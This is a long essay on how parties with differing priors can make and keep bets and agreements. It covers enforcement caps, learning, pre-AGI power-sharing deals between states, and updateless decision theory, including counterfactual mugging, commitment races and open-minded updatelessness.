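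They can save the deal by capping the score. If Alice is two ahead and another red cake arrives, she gets the cake but her lead stays at two. With the cap, neither of them ever has a reason to quit. It lowers the value of the deal at signing by less than 1 for each of them, so in this case they lose very little by making the deal enforceable.

Beker and Espino (2015), in *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns*, prove that a cap of this kind is a general feature of such deals. In their model, people with different priors share income over an unlimited number of periods, and anyone can leave for good and live on their own income. The best enforceable deal between two people first updates their weights as the weight-shifting theorem requires. If either person's new weight is too low to keep them in the deal, the deal raises it just enough that they stay and lowers the other's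 to match. The weights change only because of the priors when enforcement is perfect, and only to keep someone from leaving when beliefs are shared.

Different priors also change what patience can achieve. In Kocherlakota's model, two patient people eventually share risk as well as they could if a court enforced their deal. Beker and Espino cite their earlier proof that, for a large class of differing priors, the best enforceable deal between two people is never fully efficient. Full efficiency would let the weights move without limit, and sooner or later one person's weight would fall so low that they would rather leave.

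The cap also protects the worse predictor, whom complete markets tend to drive out. In Beker and Espino's model, each person's consumption always stays above a positive minimum, even if one of them is always wrong. Judged by the parties' initial priors, this protection is a drawback of weak enforcement, but anyone who doubts that bets between people with different priors bring real gains may consider it a benefit.

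### What happens when the parties learn

Beker and Espino prove that both people survive this way when neither ever learns. The repeated cake bet relies on the same assumption, and even a little learning can destroy it.

Suppose Bob is 99% sure that 90% of cakes are green, and gives a 1% chance to Alice's theory that 90% are red. Alice is 99% sure of her theory and gives Bob's a 1% chance. At the start each expects 26.8 from a bet, almost as much as before. But each red cake divides the odds Bob gives his own theory by nine.

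| Red cakes in a row | Bob's confidence in his own theory | What Bob expects from the next bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 26.8 |
| 1 | 92% | 25.0 |
| 2 | 55% | 16.2 |
| 3 | 12% | 5.9 |

If δ is 0.9, Bob will certainly quit after three losses in a row, because he will have little hope of winning. Alice will also quit once she is three behind, and Bob can foresee this. So after his first loss, he can win at most three more times before she quits. Each win brings him 10 more than half a cake would. Allowing for the delay and the chance that he loses again, those wins are worth about 18.4 to him, less than the 20 he can seize at once. He therefore reneges after a single loss, and Alice would do the same.

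At this discount factor, two people who never doubt themselves can go on betting forever, but two people who are each 1% unsure cannot complete a single bet without a court. As the unsure pair learn, their beliefs converge, so future bets become less valuable and they have less to lose by quitting. Bob's doubt protects him from ruin by limiting how much weight he can lose, but it also makes it harder for him to keep his word. Partners who keep finding new things to disagree about have less of a problem, because they may learn little about the next product from losing a bet on the last one.

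### When one ruling settles everything

Learning has its largest effect when one piece of evidence reveals who will win from then on. Bowen, Lammert and Levkun study such agreements in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (2025). Two parties join an agreement that favours one of them, but neither knows which. While it is in force, the favoured party receives rewards at random times and the other receives nothing. A reward can represent a favourable ruling in a dispute that the agreement's text did not settle. Either party can leave at any time without penalty, which ends the agreement for both and gives each a steady, safe income.

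Suppose each party's safe income is 0.5 a year, a ruling is worth 2, and the favoured party wins one ruling a year on average. A party joins if its chance of being favoured is at least 25%, because 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. If both put the first party's chance at 80%, the second expects only 0.4 a year and refuses, although the agreement would raise their combined income from 1 to 2 a year. If both put it at 50%, they both join, but the first ruling shows who is favoured and the other party leaves at once. Bowen and colleagues conclude that some efficient agreements never start and all the others eventually end.

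In the repeated cake bet, Bob stays after a loss because he still expects to win the next round. Here the losing party knows it will never win, so it leaves however patient it is. The favoured party could afford to pay it to stay, but the model leaves out such payments.

A party can also leave without losing a ruling. If a party's rulings would come faster when it was favoured, a long wait without a ruling is evidence against it. It grows less hopeful as it waits, and eventually gives up.

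Bowen and colleagues give the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, founded in 1995, as an example. The organisation's rules allowed countries to impose protective tariffs in special cases but did not make clear which cases qualified. Early rulings against the United States became precedents. The United States learned that it would probably keep losing, and it disabled the body in 2019.

The parties in the model start with a common prior and share the same beliefs throughout, so agreements can break down in this way without any disagreement. If the parties had different priors, both could be confident of being favoured. Each needs only a 25% chance by its own estimate, so more agreements would start, but the first ruling would still end them.

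Delaying the evidence can keep such an agreement in force. Bowen and colleagues find that when an agreement also benefits outsiders, as low tariffs benefit consumers, and those benefits matter enough, the best rate of rulings is the slowest at which both parties will still join. The parties themselves would prefer to get their rewards sooner. Carol and Dan faced a similar trade-off when they could gain by refusing a free fourth test.

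### Sharing power before advanced AI

The stakes could be far higher in an agreement between states about who will control the world's resources. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the research organisation Forethought considers deals that people might make before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI would greatly accelerate technological progress. Forethought argues that some deals are possible only while the outcome is unknown, just as a homeowner cannot buy insurance after the fire.

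In its main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take almost everything. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. If the odds are even, each side's expected utility from the gamble is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, the same as from a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each side 5,000.

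If a side has a probability *p* of winning, its gamble is worth a sure 10^(4*p*) units. Forethought defines the surplus from a deal as what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received just enough to give up its gamble:

10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*)).

The surplus is 9,800 at even odds and falls as the odds move away from even. Suppose the odds are even today, and news tomorrow will move one side's chance to 90% or 10% with equal probability. The surplus will be 6,016 in both cases, so waiting reduces the two sides' combined surplus by 3,784. In general, two sides who update correctly on the same information expect news to spread out the possible values of *p* without changing its average. Because the surplus is a concave function of *p*, its average after the news is never higher than its value before.

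The stronger side may still want to wait if the two always divide the surplus evenly, because its position if talks fail improves on average with delay. The weaker side can then offer it a larger share of today's surplus, so that both are better off signing immediately.

In these deals, both sides accept the same odds and gain by avoiding a risk, like the homeowner and the insurer. If they disagree because both are optimistic, each asks for more before it will give up its gamble. The last column of this table repeats the calculation for two sides that each give themselves the same chance of winning.

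| Chance of winning | Surplus if one side has this chance and both agree on it | Surplus if each side gives itself this chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 | 2,038 |
| 95% | 3,688 | −2,619 |
| 99% | 879 | −8,240 |

If each side is 90% sure of winning, each needs 3,981 units, and a fixed split is still possible. It becomes impossible once each side is more than about 92.5% sure. At 95%, for example, each needs 6,310 units, and together they need more than there is.

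The optimism that makes the cake bet possible also keeps the two sides from agreeing on a fixed split, but they could bet on who is ahead. If each is 95% sure of winning, they could agree that whichever side proves to be ahead takes 9,500 units and leaves 500 for the other. Each expects a utility of 3.91 from this bet and 3.80 from the race. They would have to find out who was ahead without letting anyone use the lead. The winner would also gain by breaking this deal, whereas the cake bet fails because the loser wants to renege.

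### Holding great powers to their word

No court can enforce a deal between the United States and China. Each side prefers an even split to racing only while it puts its own chance of winning at 92.5% or less, so by default the deal lasts until one side becomes more confident than that. Forethought discusses several devices that might make the deal last longer.

The two sides could grow stronger at the same pace and answer every small breach with a small retaliation, which would make the agreement a repeated game like the one with the cakes. This works only if each side can observe the other's strength, no single breach is decisive, and both are patient. Arms control treaties have worked in a similar way, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable and had less to gain from breaking the deal. But if a state can build the decisive technology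 in secret, the other side may be unable to retaliate by the time it sees a breach.

Another approach is to agree on less at a time. A treaty might cover only the resources that will be useful in the next 20 years and leave the rest for later talks. Forethought points to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth. But if one side has pulled ahead by the time of the later talks, the new terms will reflect that lead, and much of the gain from agreeing early will disappear. Both sides may also race for a stronger position before the treaty expires, which could cause it to collapse early.

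Each side could instead bind itself by authorizing AI systems to retaliate against a breach even when retaliation no longer served any purpose, or to damage that side if it broke the terms itself. An updateless agent would keep its word without such a system. Other parties would have to prove that they were bound, which is difficult. A state can announce that it has installed such a system, but its rival may have no way to check what the system would do.

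Or the two parties could jointly build an enforcer, such as an impartial military force run by AI systems that are bound to the treaty. An enforcer strong enough to restrain great powers has always been an obvious target for capture. Forethought thinks that jointly designed AI systems might be tamper-proof and easy to verify, but nobody has built such an enforcer, and leaders may not entrust their countries to an untested one. Forethought is unsure whether any combination of these devices would work, but is "more hopeful than not".

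### Courts, deposits and ways out

Private parties can use courts to enforce agreements such as an earnout clause, which ties part of a company's sale price to later results. They can also leave deposits with a trustee. If Alice and Bob each deposit something worth 20, even a single cake bet holds, because a loser who reneged would forfeit as much as he or she could seize. If they will bet repeatedly with a discount factor of 0.5, the prospect of future bets is worth 7 to the loser, so a deposit of 13 is enough. However, neither can use the deposit in the meantime.

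Deposits do not work for wealth that nobody has yet. Forethought imagines a government giving every citizen a claim to distant stars that turns out to be worth far more than all present wealth. To bet on such a windfall, people would have to pledge future income, but in most common law countries they generally cannot sign away income from a contract that does not yet exist. If the government auctioned the stars instead, people could stake present wealth, since the winner of the bet could buy more at the auction.

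Perfect enforcement would also hold people to foolish deals. Forethought therefore suggests voiding a deal if it later becomes clear that one party seriously misjudged the terms, given what was knowable at the time. Courts already release people from contracts signed under duress or by mistake, and the parties could name a future AI model to make a broader judgement. Forethought recognises that the judge would have to distinguish mistakes from regret.

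That is especially hard when the parties had different priors. A judge who uses a single prior must conclude that at least one party was wrong from the start, and the evidence will usually point to the loser. If the judge voids the bet whenever the loser's prior looks foolish, Bob gets out of it after every red cake and Alice after every green one. They then halve every cake, as they would without a contract.

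Forethought's other safeguard is a cap on stakes, for example 10% of each person's eventual claim on future resources. A cap limits the harm from a bad bet without requiring anyone to judge the priors, and it can make the bet easier to enforce. Suppose Alice and Bob bet repeatedly on how to divide a fixed sum of money, each is 90% sure of winning, and each person's utility is the square root of what they receive. If the winner takes everything, the loser complies only if their discount factor is at least 0.79, but 0.57 is enough if each stakes only a tenth of an equal share.

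## Whether updateless reasoning keeps a party to its deal

Courts, deposits and the prospect of future bets keep Bob to his deal by leaving him worse off if he breaks it. An updateless agent carries out the policy that ranked best under its prior, so it would sometimes keep the deal even if there were no penalty for breaking it.

### Paying after the coin has landed

The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. You first hear of the game when Omega tells you the coin has landed tails and asks for the money.

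Paying now brings you nothing. Before the toss, however, being someone who would pay had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, compared with zero for refusing. With advance notice, you could have signed a contract that penalised you for refusing. Nesov rules this out by making the request a surprise, so only your way of reasoning can make you pay.

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal decision theory and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing to pay. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it brings about, while evidential decision theory also considers what the action is evidence for. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends paying. An agent using it follows the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, where a policy is a complete list of what to do after each possible observation.

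Such an agent can still act on what it learns, since a policy can prescribe one action after a red light and another after a blue one. But when it ranks policies, it keeps counting outcomes that its observations have ruled out. With these sums, paying is the better policy if Omega's predictions are right more than 50.5% of the time.

The answer depends on the prior. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines a second being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you will meet one of the two, paying Omega is the better policy only when your prior probability of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. Nesov's example leaves No-mega out, so it shows what an updateless agent does when its prior contains only the game as described.

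### Bob after the red cake

Once Bob sees that the cake is red, he is in the same position as someone whose coin has landed tails. Giving up the cake brings him nothing, but Alice may have signed only because he was willing to give it up. The table shows the expected value of each policy under Bob's prior, assuming that Alice would keep her word if the cake were green and that they halve the cake if there is no deal or if Bob reneges.

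| Bob's policy | If Alice signs | If Alice refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Comply if the cake is red | 27 | 20 |
| Renege if the cake is red | 29 | 20 |

If Alice's decision to sign does not depend on Bob's policy, reneging is better for Bob under his prior. Complying is better only if it makes her sufficiently more likely to sign. Suppose she predicts his behaviour correctly with probability *r*, and signs only if she predicts that he will comply. Complying is then worth 27*r* + 20(1 − *r*) and reneging 20*r* + 29(1 − *r*), so complying is better when *r* is above 9/16, or about 56%, which is only slightly better than chance.

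If Alice cannot judge Bob at all, she may sign anyway. By her prior, the deal is worth 18 + 9*s*, where *s* is the probability that Bob will comply, so she prefers it to an even split if *s* is above 22%. She might estimate *s* to be that high from what she knows of people in general. Bob's policy then doesn't affect her decision, so if he is updateless he will sign and renege. Updateless reasoning therefore differs from honesty, because it makes Bob keep a promise only when Alice's acceptance depended on whether he would keep it.

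Alice has to be predictable too. If she would seize half of a green cake, a policy of complying when the cake is red leaves Bob with an expected 18, less than he gets without a deal. His best policy is to comply only with someone who would do the same for him.

Being updateless helps only if the other side can see it. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni calls it a big assumption that an agent can make its updatelessness credible to others. Alice would need to know both how Bob reasons and what his prior is. If he secretly gave green only a 60% chance, complying would be worth 18 to him, so he would sign only if he meant to renege.

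The time at which Bob's prior is fixed also matters. If he takes up updateless reasoning only after seeing the red cake, and treats his current beliefs as his prior, he is already certain of red and has no reason to comply. Using an earlier prior does no harm if he reached 90% on green by conditioning on evidence, because he had that evidence when he signed, whatever the colour turned out to be. But if he merely changed his mind, his earlier prior may have put green at 50%. The bet was worth 15 under that prior, so he should not have signed.

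If Bob can show Alice his policy before she signs, he may not need an unusual decision theory. DiGiovanni points out that an agent using causal decision theory can also bind itself, for example by handing its decision to a program that cooperates only with an identical program. Such an agent would willingly do this before the robot looks at the cake. Updateless reasoning adds something only when a party has no way to bind itself or did not foresee the need to.

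### Whether news should change what counts as fair

Bob might defend reneging by arguing that people devised standards of fairness so that parties with different aims could work together. If new information points to a different bargain, the parties could strike that one instead. If they keep the old one, the losing party's only reason to cooperate is a commitment it made when it knew less, and it seems strange to bind oneself to something that may later look foolish.

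The first part of this argument fails for Alice and Bob, because a new bargain requires Alice's consent and no change to an efficient deal would appeal to both of them. The practical purpose of fairness also counts against Bob. Fairness is meant to bring the two together, and a standard that changes with the news does this less well. If both expect to apply a fresh standard after seeing the colour, neither gains anything by signing.

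It is harder to say whether Bob should keep the deal now. He signed because he and Alice both gained by binding themselves, but complying now brings him no further benefit. His promise is like a lottery ticket that he issued in exchange for something he wanted, and Alice now holds the winning ticket. The decision theories disagree about whether he should honour it.

The argument for paying in counterfactual mugging also gives Bob a reason to comply. He should follow the strategy he would have chosen before he knew the colour, even though it is too late for him to benefit. His reason to comply is in one respect stronger than the mugging victim's, because he agreed to the deal in advance and would have taken the cake if the colour had been green.

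In another respect, Bob's case is weaker. Everyone agrees that Omega's coin was fair, so even a bystander can see that paying was the better policy. The comparison therefore fits Erin and Frank, who agree on the odds of each game before bargaining over it. Bob's policy was good only according to his own prior. The analogy can show that he should keep acting on that prior, but only if he still has reason to trust it.

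A symmetrical version of the mugging does not require this trust. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays is certain to gain $9,900, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. The doctors' rule for reading tests is somewhat similar, because its average payoff is higher whichever cause is true. Dan therefore has a better reason than Bob to keep to the policy he agreed to.

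### Facts that thinking alone could settle

Some disagreements are about things nobody needs to observe, such as the result of a long calculation. Wei Dai gives an example in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. You want only paperclips, and a rival wants only staples. Omega has calculated the millionth digit of pi. Because it was odd, Omega gave you control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If it had been even, your rival would have received a universe that can produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. You check the digit and confirm that it is odd.

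The rival now asks for control, because you would both have agreed to swap before either of you knew the digit. The swap would have given you a 50% chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of a 50% chance of 10¹⁰.

In the comments on Wei Dai's problem, Nesov first argued for keeping control, because both parties can calculate the digit and so know that the other universe is impossible. The rival therefore has nothing to offer. Wei Dai replied by asking what you would do if you could choose your successor's decision theory before calculating the digit. You would apparently choose one that handed over control. Nesov changed position several times and admitted being confused. Nesov also argued that learning the digit strengthens the winner and weakens the loser, so the loser's prize shrinks.

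*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggests that someone who must write a decision procedure while still uncertain about a bet will probably want the procedure to pay even if it is later shown a proof that the bet was lost. The procedure would then keep acting on its prior despite what it learns by reasoning, as well as what it learns by observation.

The issue matters for ordinary bargains because parties often disagree about the result a model or calculation will give. If Bob may refuse to pay because the outcome he bet on was never possible, he may also refuse to honor the cake deal, because the cake was already red when he signed. But if he must ignore the results of his own thinking, he has to decide which thoughts came early enough to count as part of his prior.

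### Reaching a deal in the first place

Even if updateless parties always kept their deals, they might fail to agree on one, because the cake bet is one of many efficient deals and some others are better for one side. Suppose Alice proposes that she get the whole cake if it is red, and a 78% chance of the whole cake and a 22% chance of half if it is green. By their own priors, this deal is worth 29.8 to Alice and 4 to Bob. Bob can propose the same deal with the parties and colors swapped.

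Each party can arrive flexible or committed to their greedy proposal. Two flexible parties agree on the cake bet, and a flexible party accepts a greedy proposal because 4 is better than nothing. If both are committed, the cake goes to waste. This is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

| | Bob flexible | Bob committed |
|---|---|---|
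| Alice flexible | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 4, Bob 29.8 |
| Alice committed | Alice 29.8, Bob 4 | Nothing for either |

Each party's best policy depends on what they believe about the other. Alice expects to do better by committing if she thinks there is more than a 59% chance that Bob is flexible. At 70%, she expects 20.8 from committing and 20.1 from staying flexible. If Bob believes the same about her, both commit and both get nothing. Each has followed the policy that was best under their own prior, and neither has broken a promise.

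This happens because the parties misjudge each other, and their disagreement about the cake makes it less likely. If both thought red and green equally likely, the flexible outcome would be an even split worth 20 to each, and a greedy proposal that left the other with 4 would be worth 28. Committing would then be better whenever the chance of a flexible opponent was above one third. Confident bettors have less reason to fight because a fair bet already gives them 27 of a possible 30.

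DiGiovanni argues that updatelessness does not solve the problem. If two updateless agents each refuse to let the other's demand influence their own, they are again playing Chicken simultaneously, and nothing guarantees that they have the same prior. Agreeing on a decision theory would not be enough, since they might still model the situation differently or consider different evidence about each other.

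### Racing to decide first

Alice could try to avoid a clash by working out what Bob will do before she chooses. If she finds that he has committed, her best response is to accept 4. But if Bob expects her to investigate and then give way, he has a reason to commit. Her willingness to learn has then weakened her bargaining position, and she ends up worse off than if both had stayed flexible.

She may therefore want to commit before she learns anything about Bob, and he has the same incentive. In the extreme case this becomes a commitment race, in which each party tries to bind itself before the other can influence it, and so makes its most important decisions when it knows least. A party can lose the race even if its opponent doesn't act earlier in time, because just by thinking about the opponent it may work out what the other has decided and then feel compelled to adapt.

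Even well-meant commitments can clash. Suppose Erin and Frank each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. They play the game in which they can take 2 each, or Erin can take 9 and leave Frank with nothing. Frank judges fairness by the Nash solution, which gives Erin 4.5 and him 1.29. Erin uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could get, so she receives 5.06 and Frank 1.13. Erin asks for what she considers fair, Frank treats it as extortion and punishes her, and they both end up with nothing.

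As defenders of updatelessness point out, an updateless agent need not fear information, because it can learn anything and still react as its prior recommends, so knowing more can't force it to give way. But its policy still has to specify which facts about the other party will influence its actions. Responding to more facts helps the agent avoid clashes but leaves it more open to exploitation. No rule strikes the right balance under every prior, so agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

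Another proposal is for parties to let thinking influence their decisions but remain updateless about observations. No party would then have a reason to avoid thinking. The proposal would end the race if every party adopted it, but a party that expected the others to adopt it could gain by committing early. Parties would also lose the paperclip swap, which depends on ignoring a calculation.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky suggests accepting unfair bargains only if both sides do worse than they would under a fair one. A party can ensure this by sometimes refusing. If Alice accepts Bob's greedy proposal 90% of the time, he can expect 26.8, slightly less than the 27 he would get by being flexible. Bob therefore gains nothing by committing to the greedy proposal, and Alice loses little by occasionally refusing it.

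The same rule greatly reduces what Erin and Frank lose through their honest disagreement. Frank can accept Erin's demand with a probability just below 89%, which leaves her with slightly less than the 4.5 he considers fair. He then expects about 1.0, which is less than his fair share but much better than nothing.

These refusals deter Bob only if he chooses his policy in response to Alice's. DiGiovanni doubts Alice can count on this, because she is deliberately not choosing hers in response to his. If Bob believes most people give in to unconditional demands, he may commit without considering her policy. The rule limits the damage when one side misjudges the other, but it would prevent clashes altogether only if almost everyone followed it or responded to those who did.

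Even very intelligent agents may not be able to avoid this problem. Intelligence helps most with tasks of fixed difficulty, but bargaining gets harder as the other side gets smarter, as Go does for a player facing a copy of itself. Better reasoning can help agents both cooperate and gain an advantage over each other, and it is unclear which ability will improve faster.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes an approach that does not require the parties to agree on what is fair. The parties reduce the harm that a clash would cause but commit to bargain as if the harm were unchanged. For example, Alice and Bob could arrange for the cake to go to a friend they both like if their demands clash, while each bargains as though it would go to waste. Without that commitment, making clashes less harmful could tempt both of them to make greedier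 demands.

### When the gains do not come from the prior

Alice and Bob gain from the cake bet only if they bargain from their priors. Once they know the colour, they agree about it and have nothing left to bet on. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) studies a kind of cooperation in which the size of the possible gains depends on posteriors.

Treutlein's players live in distant parts of a very large universe and cannot communicate. If they reason alike, each can treat its own choice to help the others as evidence that the others will help in return. Each player has a type, which describes its values and circumstances. The players share a prior over types, and each updates it after learning its own type.

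In one example there are two types, with prior probabilities of 75% and 25%. A player's own type reveals nothing about anyone else's, so all players end up with the same posterior beliefs about one another. Without cooperation, the common type gets 0.75 and the rare type 0.25. Treutlein then applies a version of the Nash solution with the prior probabilities as exponents, which maximises

(*x*₁ − 0.75)^(3/4) × (*x*₂ − 0.25)^(1/4),

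where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the expected utilities of the two types. The result is about 0.92 for the common type and 0.39 for the rare one. With equal exponents it would be about 0.88 and 0.48. In this example, the posteriors determine which outcomes are possible, and the prior weights affect only which of them the players choose.

In another example, both types have the same prior probability, but each player gives a probability *p* to any other player being of its own type. Each then gains a fraction

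√(1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*)) / *p* − 1

over what it could get alone. This is 41% when *p* is one half, 5% when *p* is three quarters and less than 1% when *p* is 90%. Here, differences in belief reduce the gains from cooperation, whereas in the cake example they create them. Treutlein's players disagree about how many others can help them, and someone who thinks potential partners are rare expects little from a deal.

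These players' beliefs differ only because they have learned different things. Treutlein warns that dropping the common prior could "completely break the analysis", so the results do not show how distant players with different priors would bargain.

### Paying for a bad prior

An updateless party that does reach a deal can lose a lot of money by keeping it. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski imagines that Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week instead. Judged by the agent's prior, each payment is as good a policy as the first, so the agent pays forever. After two years it has paid $10,400, even though it has long known that the coin did not land heads.

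The same thing can happen when Alice and Bob, each 99% sure of their own theory, agree to bet on every future cake. An updateless Bob whom Alice can predict would keep paying even after three red cakes in a row, when he has little hope of winning the next bet. He continues because the original policy still looks good under his prior.

An updateless party also gives up a form of protection. In Beker and Espino's model, the worse predictor keeps a minimum share only because they could otherwise leave. An updateless party may stay even without that minimum, so its share can fall much further.

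A defender can reply that an agent has no better guide than its own prior. The prior contains everything the agent believes, including how it expects to learn, and an agent following it accepts a loss in one case only for a greater benefit in another. Demski answers that a reason that looks good under the prior may still be a bad one. People can rationally trust someone else's beliefs, or their own future beliefs, more than their present ones without knowing those beliefs in detail.

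Demski also argues that examples such as counterfactual mugging tacitly assume that the agent's prior matches the problem described. The coin is fair, and the agent believes from the start that it is fair. A realistic agent has to learn what situation it is in, so it needs a broad prior that gives some weight to many strange possibilities. In Demski's example, an updateless agent's prior assigns a 50% chance to living in a world where lizards reward people for not being updateless. If the reward is large enough, the agent refuses to pay Omega on Earth, even after it has learned that Earth has no such lizards.

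A much smaller chance could have the same effect on Bob. Complying is worth 7 more to him than having no deal. If his prior gives a 1% chance to a world in which someone rewards people who would break such deals, a reward above 693 is enough to make him renege on Alice in this one, because he still chooses according to his prior.

Demski asks what prior we would give an AI system otherwise built to serve human interests. Suppose we had narrowed the human prior to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster. We would want the system to find out which was right rather than keep acting on an even mixture of the two. Demski concludes that people who are unsure which prior they endorse have reason to keep learning about that too.

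However, an exception for bad priors must not release everyone who loses a bet. Red was nine times as likely under Alice's prior as under Bob's, so a red cake is evidence against Bob's prior. If he may abandon his prior whenever the evidence favours hers, he can renege in exactly the case where he owes her the cake. An exception limited to possibilities a party had never considered, as in open-minded updatelessness, would not release him, because he always knew the cake might be red.

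## Proposals to revise the prior or to bargain over it

One way to correct a bad prior without excusing every lost bet is to let a party revise its prior only when it becomes aware of something it had never considered. Another is to treat the hypotheses within one agent's prior as parties to a bargain, so that the agent cannot sacrifice any one hypothesis entirely to the others.

### Possibilities nobody had thought of

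*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) starts from the fact that people can be unaware of a possibility as well as uncertain about it. A player halfway through a board game, for example, may not know that an important rule exists. A closed-minded updateless agent that discovers the rule carries on with its old plan, even if the plan calls for a move the rule forbids. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have had at the outset, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior among those that fit what it has already done.

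Their example is a game of Chicken. Grace's opponent moves first, after predicting her policy perfectly. An ordinary opponent goes straight if Grace would respond by swerving, and swerves if she would go straight regardless. Grace has only considered ordinary opponents, so she plans to go straight whatever happens. Then she sees her opponent going straight, and it occurs to her that some drivers never swerve.

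| Grace's policy | Ordinary opponent | Opponent who never swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight whatever happens | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve if the opponent goes straight | −1 | −1 |

If *p* is the prior probability she should have given to drivers who never swerve, going straight is worth −10*p*, so she should swerve if *p* is above 10%. For example, she swerves if she treats the two kinds of driver as equally likely.

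This differs from ordinary updating. If Grace decides that *p* should have been 5% and conditions on what she sees, she will be certain that this opponent never swerves, because an ordinary one would have predicted her plan and swerved. She will therefore swerve herself. But an open-minded updateless Grace only adds the new hypothesis to her prior and does not condition on her opponent's move. Under that prior, she loses 0.5 on average by going straight and 1 by swerving, so she goes straight and crashes.

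### Which deals would reopen

A red cake alone does not release Bob from the deal. But suppose it then occurs to him that bakers may choose colours by season, and he decides that a prior that allowed for this would have given green a probability of only 60%. Under that prior the bet was worth 18 to him, less than half a cake. If Alice would have signed only with someone who was going to comply, his best policy under that prior was to make no deal, so he now reneges. If allowing for the seasons had lowered green only to 80%, the bet would have been worth 24, and he would give up the red cake.

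A new outcome need not change the deal. Suppose Bob realises that cakes can be blue, gives this a prior probability of 10%, and scales red and green down proportionally, to 9% and 81%. If he and Alice would halve a blue cake, the deal was worth 0.81 × 30 + 0.10 × 20 = 26.3 to him. The deal is worth more than 20 to him for any probability of blue below 100%, so he still owes Alice the cake if it is red.

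Keeping the old ratios is called reverse Bayesianism. Macé and colleagues note that several philosophers deny it can be a general rule, because a new possibility, such as the baker's seasonal habits, may itself be evidence about the old ones.

Alice can therefore rely on Bob after events he foresaw, unless he discovers something that would have changed his odds on them too much. But he has a strong motive to look for overlooked possibilities after a red cake and none after a green one. She can tolerate some risk of this, since she needs only a 22% chance that he will comply. If she thinks the chance is lower, Bob may have to give up his open-mindedness to get her to sign. Macé and colleagues similarly suggest that an open-minded agent might choose to close its mind if others find a fixed policy easier to simulate, since that makes the policy a more effective commitment.

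Opponents can also exploit open-mindedness. Suppose Grace would put *p* above 10% once the idea of drivers who never swerve occurred to her. An ordinary opponent who predicts this goes straight in order to give her the idea, and she swerves, getting −1 instead of 0. She could refuse to revise her prior whenever that would expose her to this trick, but then she would crash into a driver who really never swerves. Macé and colleagues show that in general no policy can both avoid exploitation and be optimal under the revised prior. They choose optimality, arguing that Grace would have accepted the same risk if she had been fully aware from the start.

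In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a commenter objects that commitment races would continue in another form. Parties would rush to make outlandish commitments so that others would learn of them, revise their priors and give in. The reply is that this only makes agents aware of things they would have wanted to know from the start. That may justify Grace in swerving, but her opponent still gains by going straight. The commenter grants that a revised prior may be harder to manipulate than updated beliefs.

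### Hypotheses as the parties to a bargain

Open-minded updatelessness needs a separate method for choosing the revised prior. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* considers letting the hypotheses in the prior bargain, with bargaining weights replacing fixed probabilities. Demski credits this idea to Scott Garrabrant and the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor.

Demski tries this out on someone with $500 whom Omega will ask for $100 five times, always because of the same coin toss. In the branch where the coin landed heads, each payment would have brought in $10,000. If the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches, it pays twice:

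| Payments | Final wealth after heads | Final wealth after tails | Product, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4.20 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6.15 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6.10 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

An updateless agent that values every dollar equally would pay all five times.

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) turns this idea into a definite rule, named after updateless decision theory. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses *H*ᵢ. The disagreement point is π_b, the policy it would follow if it simply updated on evidence as it arrived. It then chooses the policy π that maximises

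∏ᵢ [E(*u* | *H*ᵢ, π) − E(*u* | *H*ᵢ, π_b)],

which is the product, over all the hypotheses, of the gain in expected utility that each predicts. The intention is that no hypothesis should do worse than it would under ordinary updating, which in effect gives each one a veto.

Whether the agent pays Omega then depends on how it divides its prior into hypotheses. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, paying is a loss under "tails", so the rule never allows it. (The calculation above allowed two payments because its disagreement point was having no money.) If both results belong to one hypothesis, that Omega tossed a fair coin, paying is a gain under that hypothesis, and the rule can allow it. Dividing the prior therefore also determines which facts the agent will be updateless about.

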